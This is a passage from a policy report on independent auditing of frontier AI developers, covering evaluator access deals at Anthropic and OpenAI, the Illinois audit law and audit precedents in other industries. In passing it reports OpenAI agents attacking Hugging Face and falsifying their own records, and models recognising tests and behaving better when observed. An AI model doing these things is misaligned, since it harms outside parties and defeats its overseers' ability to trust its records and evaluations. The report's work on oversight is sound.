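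OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how well it monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI later told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary might not have known that anything was missing.

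Assessors tried to get better terms that autumn, after the September letter calling for standards. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff had already contributed to AEF-1, the evaluators' standard covering independence, access and transparency. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

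Both companies had wanted considerable control over what assessors published because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

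METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which is similar to an employee's. Assessors at the middle level have less access, but they can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio remains at the lowest level, which is for narrow investigations, while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

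OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether agreed models try to subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
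| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that OpenAI can't technically provide, or that it withholds for security or to protect intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
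| Response to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's terms with OpenAI, which let METR set its own priorities within the limits agreed for the training run it will study. OpenAI had agreed only preliminarily to a second METR assessment of its monitoring.

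Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that its client might buy has a reason to please the client, but Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence.

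Under the terms in the table, neither company can suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if OpenAI removes the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions because it is confidential, readers will have to take that conclusion on trust.

Apollo's rule on interviews could have a greater effect. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, but no document records it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip, and perhaps employees from being misquoted, but it also gives OpenAI control over the kind of evidence that is least likely to be written down.

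Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

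OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may satisfy the accord but don't fulfil Altman's September promise. He is right about the promise, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would struggle to do most jobs. Anthropic has come much closer to fulfilling its own pledge, at least with METR, although its other partnerships are at an early stage.

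METR's terms at Anthropic also meet most of its October proposals. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them when the need is great enough. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

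Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, whereas Anthropic invited METR. NDTV reports that experts think letting companies choose their assessors threatens independence.

Close contact can also influence an assessor without any threat. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, even if they try. METR's team at Anthropic shares an office with the people whose work it checks, and may come to see problems the way those people do. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, because auditors there became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about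 three days a year at each plant, so they had much less time than METR's team to form friendships with the people they audited.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says he also helped investigate it.

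In posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed that access for her work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it. All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

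OpenAI denies this. It says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it told NPR that each had done so more than once. It also said the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company's research leaders said in a statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in an open letter from the three, including continued work with outside assessors, and said it was finalising contracts with the assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

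OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with the researchers' denials. The dismissals have not been proven to be retaliation, and both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a reasonable rule on confidential information and enforce it more strictly against people who talk to assessors.

They could still discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, as the three researchers warned. Apollo's rules may add to the problem. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a manager couldn't do so in such a conversation without the company knowing about it. Private interviews, as METR proposed, would help, and so would a written rule, agreed before the assessment begins, on what employees may tell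 the assessors.

### Who pays METR

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments of AI companies, according to its *Featured Research*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences support it, as does the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Boise State Public Radio's report on OpenAI's November agreements doesn't mention whether the company pays the other three assessors. Those assessors should disclose this in their own reports.

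Donations can support a small number of expensive assessments. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. That would pay for around 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues suggest, if METR spent the money on nothing else. But METR also has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses, as its founder explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. A legal requirement that covered every large developer year after year would need a steadier source of money than donations.

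Donors' opinions may also make an auditor seem biased. Some of METR's supporters are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, so a developer might suspect METR of exaggerating those risks. Its record doesn't suggest this, as it has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them.

METR still depends on AI companies for things other than money. The companies give it access to confidential information and free use of their models, which would otherwise be a significant expense. If a company doesn't invite METR back, METR loses evidence that it can't buy elsewhere. Apollo will face a similar pressure when its four months at OpenAI end. But assessors also have a reason to protect their reputation for candour, because a company gains little credibility from a report by someone nobody trusts.

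### Remedies and what they cost

If the state chose the auditor, a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Suppose, for illustration, that three qualified auditors have a 40, 60 and 80 per cent chance of reporting a particular failure. If the state assigned one at random, the average chance would be 60 per cent. A developer that knew the auditors' habits and wanted an easy audit could reduce it to 40 per cent by hiring the most lenient.

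California's November report recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. This would be difficult because assessors are scarce and specialised. SecureBio and METR, for example, couldn't easily do each other's work. For some subjects the state might have only one or two groups to choose from. Officials could also assign a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. This would be harder if they had to choose at random from a published list of qualified auditors.

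Central funding would stop a developer from threatening to withhold an auditor's fee. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their revenue, which would also help smaller developers. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $5 million, and one with revenue of $500 million would pay $50,000. Large developers might object to paying for their rivals' audits. Someone would also have to set the auditors' fees. If the fees were too low, auditors might skip work, as they seem to have done in Gujarat, while excessive fees would waste money.

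Central funding works badly if companies can still choose who supervises them. America's Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to its supervision in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

California's report also proposes letting the state withdraw a verifier's licence for lack of independence. Auditors in Gujarat already needed certificates and risked losing them, yet false reports were common. The threat of losing a licence may therefore deter little if nobody checks for bad work. Strict licensing requirements could also keep out new assessors when there are already too few.

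Gujarat limited auditors to three years at the same plant, but plants still chose and paid each new auditor, and false reports continued. In AI, rotating audit firms would also lose knowledge, because a new team would need months to learn how a company's systems and records fit together. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but the 2002 reform of American auditing didn't include it. The reform did require the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. A similar rule for AI would bring in a fresh view without losing everything the audit firm had learned.

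An assessor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team leaves to become the company's chief executive or finance chief. A cooling-off period for AI assessors could also reassure developers, which worry that assessors will take their secrets to rivals. But assessment organisations already struggle to compete with developers for staff, and a long ban on joining any AI company would make recruitment harder. A narrower ban could apply only to people who led an assessment, and only to the company they examined.

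State assignment and central funding wouldn't by themselves give an auditor access to a developer's records or the right to publish. The law would have to grant both. Developers have legitimate reasons for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A neutral official who could read the unredacted report might settle disputes over what to publish, but that would give one more person access to the secrets.

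The repeat checks in Gujarat are the closest tested equivalent of the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. If repeating an AI audit cost as much as the original, checking one in five would raise the total cost by 20 per cent. A second team would also need access to confidential material, and couldn't always reproduce an interview or an old version of a model. Even so, repeat checks are probably the most necessary of these remedies, because without them a regulator can't tell which auditors deserve a bonus and which should lose their licence.

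## Whether there are standards, methods and people for these audits

CCIA (2026) thought the Illinois audit requirement was premature, and NetChoice (2026) called it an "impossible compliance obligation". Whether they were right depends on what the auditor has to do. Auditors have long checked whether organisations follow their own written procedures, but nobody has a settled method for deciding whether a frontier model is safe.

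### What "generally accepted" can mean

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" are professional rules for how auditors work. Auditors must be independent of the client, plan the work, collect enough evidence to support their opinion and keep records of what they did. Similar rules apply when accountants check claims about other matters, such as a company's computer security. Auditors take the criteria for good accounts or a secure network from other sources, such as accounting rules for accounts.

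An auditor in Illinois could therefore use the accountants' working rules today, and take the criteria from the Act's section on frameworks and the company's own framework. NetChoice conflates the rules with the criteria when it says that companies can't comply with auditing standards that don't exist. NetChoice is right that there are no agreed criteria for a safe model, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to apply any.

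Some of the vague terms that NetChoice attacks also matter less than it suggests. The definitions and the audit section in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text contain no test of "unreasonable" risk and no category of risk to children. "Meaningful human oversight" appears only in the definition of a catastrophic risk.

The accountants' rules could even make the audit stricter, because they require criteria precise enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. An auditor who followed them should decline to give an opinion on a promise so vague that no conduct could break it. But the Illinois auditor need not be an accountant, and a developer could look for one who would give an opinion anyway.

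### How a weak framework passes

The Act requires a developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. It doesn't set a minimum for any of them.

Suppose one developer promises that at least 20 outside experts will try to get help with a biological weapon from each new model before its release. It releases four models in a year, but only 17 experts test the last one. Another developer promises to assess biological risk "in a manner appropriate to the model", and one employee spends an afternoon on each release. The auditor may have to report a deviation at the first company, while the second passes.

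The more careful company looks worse, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less next year. The duty to publish and justify such a change limits this a little. A reader who sees only that both companies "substantially complied" would not learn how they differ.

Auditors could reduce the problem without a change in the law by stating which commitments were specific enough to test. If an auditor could test only 15 of a framework's 40 commitments, readers would learn that most of them were too vague to test. Judging whether the 15 were strong enough would still require a standard that the company didn't write.

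### What standards bodies have written

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. SecureBio, which helped write it, applies the standard by publishing which versions of a model it received and never accepting funding that depends on the results. Developers can mark confidential information for removal, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

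These conditions can reveal a poor assessment even when the assessor can't improve it. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ultimately got four days. It disclosed the shortfall because it had adopted the standard, so readers can weigh the results accordingly. AEF-1 doesn't state what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

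Governments are working on test methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has produced guidance for third-party evaluators. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another language model, scores the answers without direct human judgement. These tests are easy to repeat, but they are only part of what an auditor would need. The guidance doesn't cover how to decide from test scores whether to release a model.

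America's standards agency, NIST, has outlined a broader standard for testing AI, which it planned to hand to international standards bodies. It didn't expect the draft to prescribe methods, because methods change too quickly. NIST has also begun a programme in which, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can submit models for testing on data that none of the models were trained on, and NIST will publish the results. That makes scores comparable, although the programme started with only three tasks and doesn't examine how a company makes decisions.

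Standards for company procedures are further along. ISO/IEC 42001 has set requirements for how an organisation manages AI since 2023, and in 2025 ISO published rules for the bodies that certify compliance with it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A certifier checks that a company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects faults, but a company can do all this and still misjudge a model. The Illinois auditor will check similar things.

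The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, describes how outsiders can check a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them, but only "where appropriate". A company could therefore decide that an outside check wasn't appropriate and still be following this guidance.

### What model tests can miss

Testers may fail to bring out a model's dangerous ability because they phrase the request badly, give the model the wrong tools or try too few times. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in only 1 per cent of attempts, and a team can run 25 independent attempts a day. The team has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one success in four days. The chance rises to over 99 per cent in 20 days, and an attacker with several months would almost certainly succeed.

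These figures are invented, but short deadlines are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects this to get worse. More time wouldn't fix a badly designed test, though. And a test that finds a dangerous ability is much more conclusive than one that doesn't.

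Test results can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Models can recognise a test from clues in the tasks, such as invented companies or suspiciously convenient passwords. Repeating the test 500 times doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching.

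Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic about present models. He told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that they don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Even if he is right, a model could still cheat on the task in front of it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Auditors could rely less on artificial tests by examining records of what models did in ordinary use, but this can reveal a danger only after the company has started using the model.

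Results also go out of date, in some cases within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same request can produce different answers by chance even if nothing has changed, so evaluators can't rely on running a test once.

The Illinois Act only partly covers model updates. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but the auditor doesn't have to return until the next yearly audit. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it could set a high threshold and make many smaller changes without publishing a new report.

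### Checking records is easier

These limits matter much less for many of the questions an Illinois auditor will ask. If a company promised that a committee would review test results before every release, the auditor can check the committee's papers to see whether it did, even if the model recognised the test.

The law firm Cooley describes AI audits as more demanding than this, telling clients to expect to substantiate difficult judgements about model safety and demonstrate that their safeguards work. The Act's text better fits the narrower reading of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, but Cooley's advice may prove right for a company whose framework is specific. If a developer promises to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, for example, the auditor has a reason to measure how many it blocks.

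Records can be wrong too, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs, so an auditor should compare logs from different systems. Still, methods exist for this part of the work, so the claim that Illinois has demanded the impossible is wrong here.

### Who could do the work

According to WIRED, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the Illinois bill, said people broadly expected that developers might use the four largest accounting firms. He thought they might also use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and Transluce. The accounting firms' strengths are almost the opposite of the Forum members' strengths.

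The accounting firms know how to test controls, document evidence and sign an opinion. Together they employ about 1.5 million people, so they could assemble teams quickly. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times (2026) that the firms can hire technical staff but will struggle to combine that expertise with an accepted audit method. Specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge, but they mostly test models and don't certify compliance.

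The Act bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other. A research relationship isn't necessarily a financial interest, so the Malackowskis' further claim that evaluators' research relationships with developers are the one arrangement the law forbids goes too far. METR's free use of companies' models would be a harder case, but METR accepts no payment for its assessments.

The same rule may cause more trouble for the large firms. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A firm that earns money reselling a developer's product probably has a financial interest in that developer. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, although Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools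 to companies. NPR found that their announcements didn't mention the possible conflict.

| Group | Best suited to | Size | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and consulting firms | Records, controls and signed opinions | Very large, with less experience of frontier models | Some sell or promote developers' products |
| Specialist evaluators | Testing models and investigating incidents | A few dozen organisations; METR has about 50 staff | Dependence on developers for access; personal ties |
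| Government institutes | Tests needing secret or security knowledge | More than 100 technical staff at the UK institute | Political pressure |

Government institutes could train auditors, test their methods and repeat some of their work, but the institutes seem unlikely to become the auditors that companies hire under the Illinois Act.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that he estimates there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees after it became an independent organisation in December 2023. It has since more than doubled in size but is still tiny. The work also needs people other than AI researchers. Guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio call for expertise ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health.

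A small number of auditors may be enough for Illinois. Suppose ten companies need a records audit each year, and each audit takes six people four months. That is 240 months of work, or 20 full-time auditors. Testing every release would take far more people. If each of the ten companies released four models a year, and separate teams of five spent 20 business days testing each model for four kinds of risk, the work would take 16,000 working days. At 220 days a year, that is about 73 specialists, more than METR's staff. Releases tend to bunch together, so busy periods would require more.

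If OpenAI wasn't willing to wait, more people wouldn't have given SecureBio longer to test Astra. A law could require developers to give assessors enough time, even before the field grows. The field would also need money to grow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it needs "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Compulsory audits would at least provide customers.

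### Facebook's clean privacy reports

American regulators have tried a loosely defined audit requirement before. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Facebook over claims that it had deceived users about their privacy. Facebook had to set up a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to use "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", a phrase much like the one in the Illinois Act.

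Facebook hired PwC to test the privacy controls that Facebook had described. In 2017 PwC reported that from February 2015 to February 2017 the controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that Facebook was protecting users' information. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but it had also collected their friends' data, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

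The public learned the scale of the leak from journalists in 2018. The FTC later alleged that Facebook hadn't screened app developers before giving them data and had enforced its rules inconsistently. Checking the company against a list of controls it wrote itself was a poor way to find missing controls.

Two years before the scandal, Berkeley law professor Chris Hoofnagle had explained the weakness in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016). An audit compares a company with an outside standard, but these assessments let the company shape the terms of its own examination. Megan Gray found in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that assessors often relied on what management told them.

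The FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 set stricter terms for assessors. They had to gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and could no longer rely mainly on management's word. The settlement also let the FTC remove an assessor and barred Facebook from misleading one. The new terms seem to have made a difference. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The company, by then called Meta, denied breaking the settlement.

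This is the worst precedent for Illinois, because both systems let the company write much of what the auditor checks. Illinois gives auditors better access to evidence and forbids misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. But unlike the FTC's second settlement, the Act doesn't expressly require auditors to look beyond management's account.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

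The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check, among other things, how the platforms handle complaints about illegal content, what they disclose about advertising, and how they assess and reduce risks to society. The last subject is closest to frontier AI. A platform's measures to reduce these risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the law gives auditors no number to check against.

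The largest platforms came under the Act in August 2023, but the European Commission's detailed rules for auditors didn't take effect until February 2024, halfway through the first year. The rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. They also specify how auditors should examine a risk assessment and what the audit report should contain. A platform gets a negative overall opinion on its legal duties if it fails any of them, which is a much stricter test than whether it "substantially complied".

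Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, were negative overall. So auditors whom companies choose and pay will sometimes publish negative findings, at least when the rules leave little room to offset them with positive ones. A platform that doesn't get a fully positive report must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and give its reasons for rejecting any.

Auditors had a weaker basis for judging the broader risks. Where the law left terms undefined, they often used the platform's own definitions and benchmarks, as an Illinois auditor might have to do. A direct test can reveal more than a review of the company's risk assessment. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping site Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products. It relied partly on mystery shoppers, who found that customers were very likely to come across unsafe goods,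 such as baby toys. Temu had based its own assessment on general information about the industry rather than specific information about its marketplace.

The rules have made the audits more uniform, and platforms now have to answer criticism in public. Nobody has yet shown that this makes users safer. But Europe's experience suggests that a legislature can start requiring audits before every method is settled, if someone is responsible for writing the missing rules.

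### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias within the year before they use them. The city council passed the law in 2021, but the city delayed enforcement until July 2023 while officials wrote the rules.

The rules specify what auditors must calculate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of female applicants, women have an "impact ratio" of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

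A more basic problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or count for more than any other factor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The investigators couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law, had no such tool or had decided that the law didn't cover their tool.

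The city did little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had also received only two complaints about the tools in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know how an employer made the decision.

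Precise criteria therefore weren't enough to make New York's law work. Illinois avoids that law's worst fault by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a large developer can't easily claim to be exempt. But New York's experience also shows the risks of weak enforcement and of requiring a measurement without deciding what should follow from a bad result.

### Do audit laws create auditors?

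Supporters of the Illinois Act, including the NYU centre, reply that professions develop because somebody needs them. The Malackowskis compare the Act to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which made audits compulsory for many American companies and so helped build the modern accounting profession.

Financial auditing supports this reply fairly well. Accountants existed before the laws, but many of their standards came later. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors hadn't inspected the stock in its warehouses or asked its supposed customers to confirm their debts, because accepted practice didn't require either step. The profession made both standard the next year, and adopted a general set of auditing standards in the late 1940s. Waiting for those standards would have delayed the laws by more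 than a decade, and perhaps longer without the demand that the laws created.

Some of the other inspection bodies, though, didn't need a law that forced companies to hire them. The Malackowskis also mention Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when insurers wanted to know which products caused fires. Entrepreneurs in Germany founded the first TÜV inspection body after a boiler exploded in 1865, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. But factory owners and insurers paid for boiler explosions and fires themselves, while much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on strangers, so developers have less reason to build an inspection profession on their own.

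Requiring audits doesn't guarantee a good auditing profession. Facebook's assessments began in 2013, and the FTC strengthened their terms only after a scandal. New York City created a small market for bias audits, but most of the employers in the study apparently didn't use it. Under the securities laws, the Securities and Exchange Commission could push accountants to improve. Waiting for a scandal to expose a bad method could do much more harm in frontier AI than it did in accounting.

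The trade groups have therefore identified a real gap, but a deadline would probably do more to fill it than a two-year study before any requirement. Requiring an audit of records and controls by 2028 doesn't look premature, but it would be premature to require auditors to certify that models are safe, because the methods can't support that conclusion. The NYU centre suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency could use it to advise auditors to gather their own evidence, list the promises that were too vague to test, and state how long they had and what they couldn't see.

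## Whether inspections and audits improved safety in other industries

An auditor can follow every rule without making anyone safer, because the faults it finds may be trivial or the company may ignore them. The frontier AI industry is too small for researchers to measure how often this happens. Other industries have thousands of factories, mines and hospitals, with records of injuries and deaths, so researchers can compare sites that inspectors visited with sites they didn't.

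### Inspectors who can fine an employer

California's workplace-safety agency chooses some employers in high-injury industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't chosen. After the inspections, the inspected employers' injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both figures are imprecise, and the true fall in injury rates could plausibly be between about 2 and 18 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

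The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so an employer could have improved them by discouraging claims. But employees are most likely to keep quiet about minor injuries. If discouraged claims explained the improvement, the number of claims should have fallen proportionally more than their cost, but their cost fell more.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they matched each inspected employer with another in the same industry and region. In a review of the study, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" because other differences between the groups might explain part of the result. The department was partly reassured because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. The study also covered only single-site businesses,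 which have little in common with a frontier developer.

Workplace inspections seem to reduce injuries more when they lead to penalties. In *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (2012), Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that injuries at Pennsylvania manufacturers fell by an average of 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a penalty. They found no such effect after inspections without penalties. However, inspectors don't penalise employers at random, and those they penalised presumably had more hazards to fix.

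### More violations, much the same pollution

Doubling the number of inspections did much less in Gujarat, the Indian state where the 2013 experiment on pollution auditors took place. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, run with the environmental regulator at 960 plants. Government inspectors made extra visits to a randomly chosen half of the plants and cited them for violations more than twice as often as the others, but these plants complied only slightly better and their average emissions barely changed.

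The way the regulator used its penalties explains much of this. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it mostly saved these penalties for extreme polluters. The extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, so they mainly found plants that were over the limit but not by enough to risk closure. A manager who received another citation and no penalty had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

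When the regulator itself chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

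As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten plants in 100 pollute badly enough to risk closure. Twenty random visits would reach two of them on average. With the same number of visits, an inspector who used neighbours' complaints and a few old readings to choose plants might reach six. Random inspections worked better in California, perhaps because inspectors there could fine employers for ordinary hazards as well as extreme ones.

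An auditor at an AI developer must similarly choose which of thousands of test environments and logs to examine. A random sample shows how common a fault is but is an inefficient way to find the most dangerous environment, so the auditor should also follow up complaints, odd results and tips from staff.

### The chemical industry before outside checks

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, is the closest precedent for AI companies' safety frameworks. Chemical companies set it up in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had to join.

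The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. They required members to have certain procedures and specialists, but let each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by replacing a toxic solvent or using less office paper. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results.

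*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It measured the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a report on members alone could have made the programme look effective.

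The finding of slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They also acknowledge that members may have reported emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study covering 1988 to 2001, was more critical of the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. A company may have felt less need to clean up once it could point to its membership.

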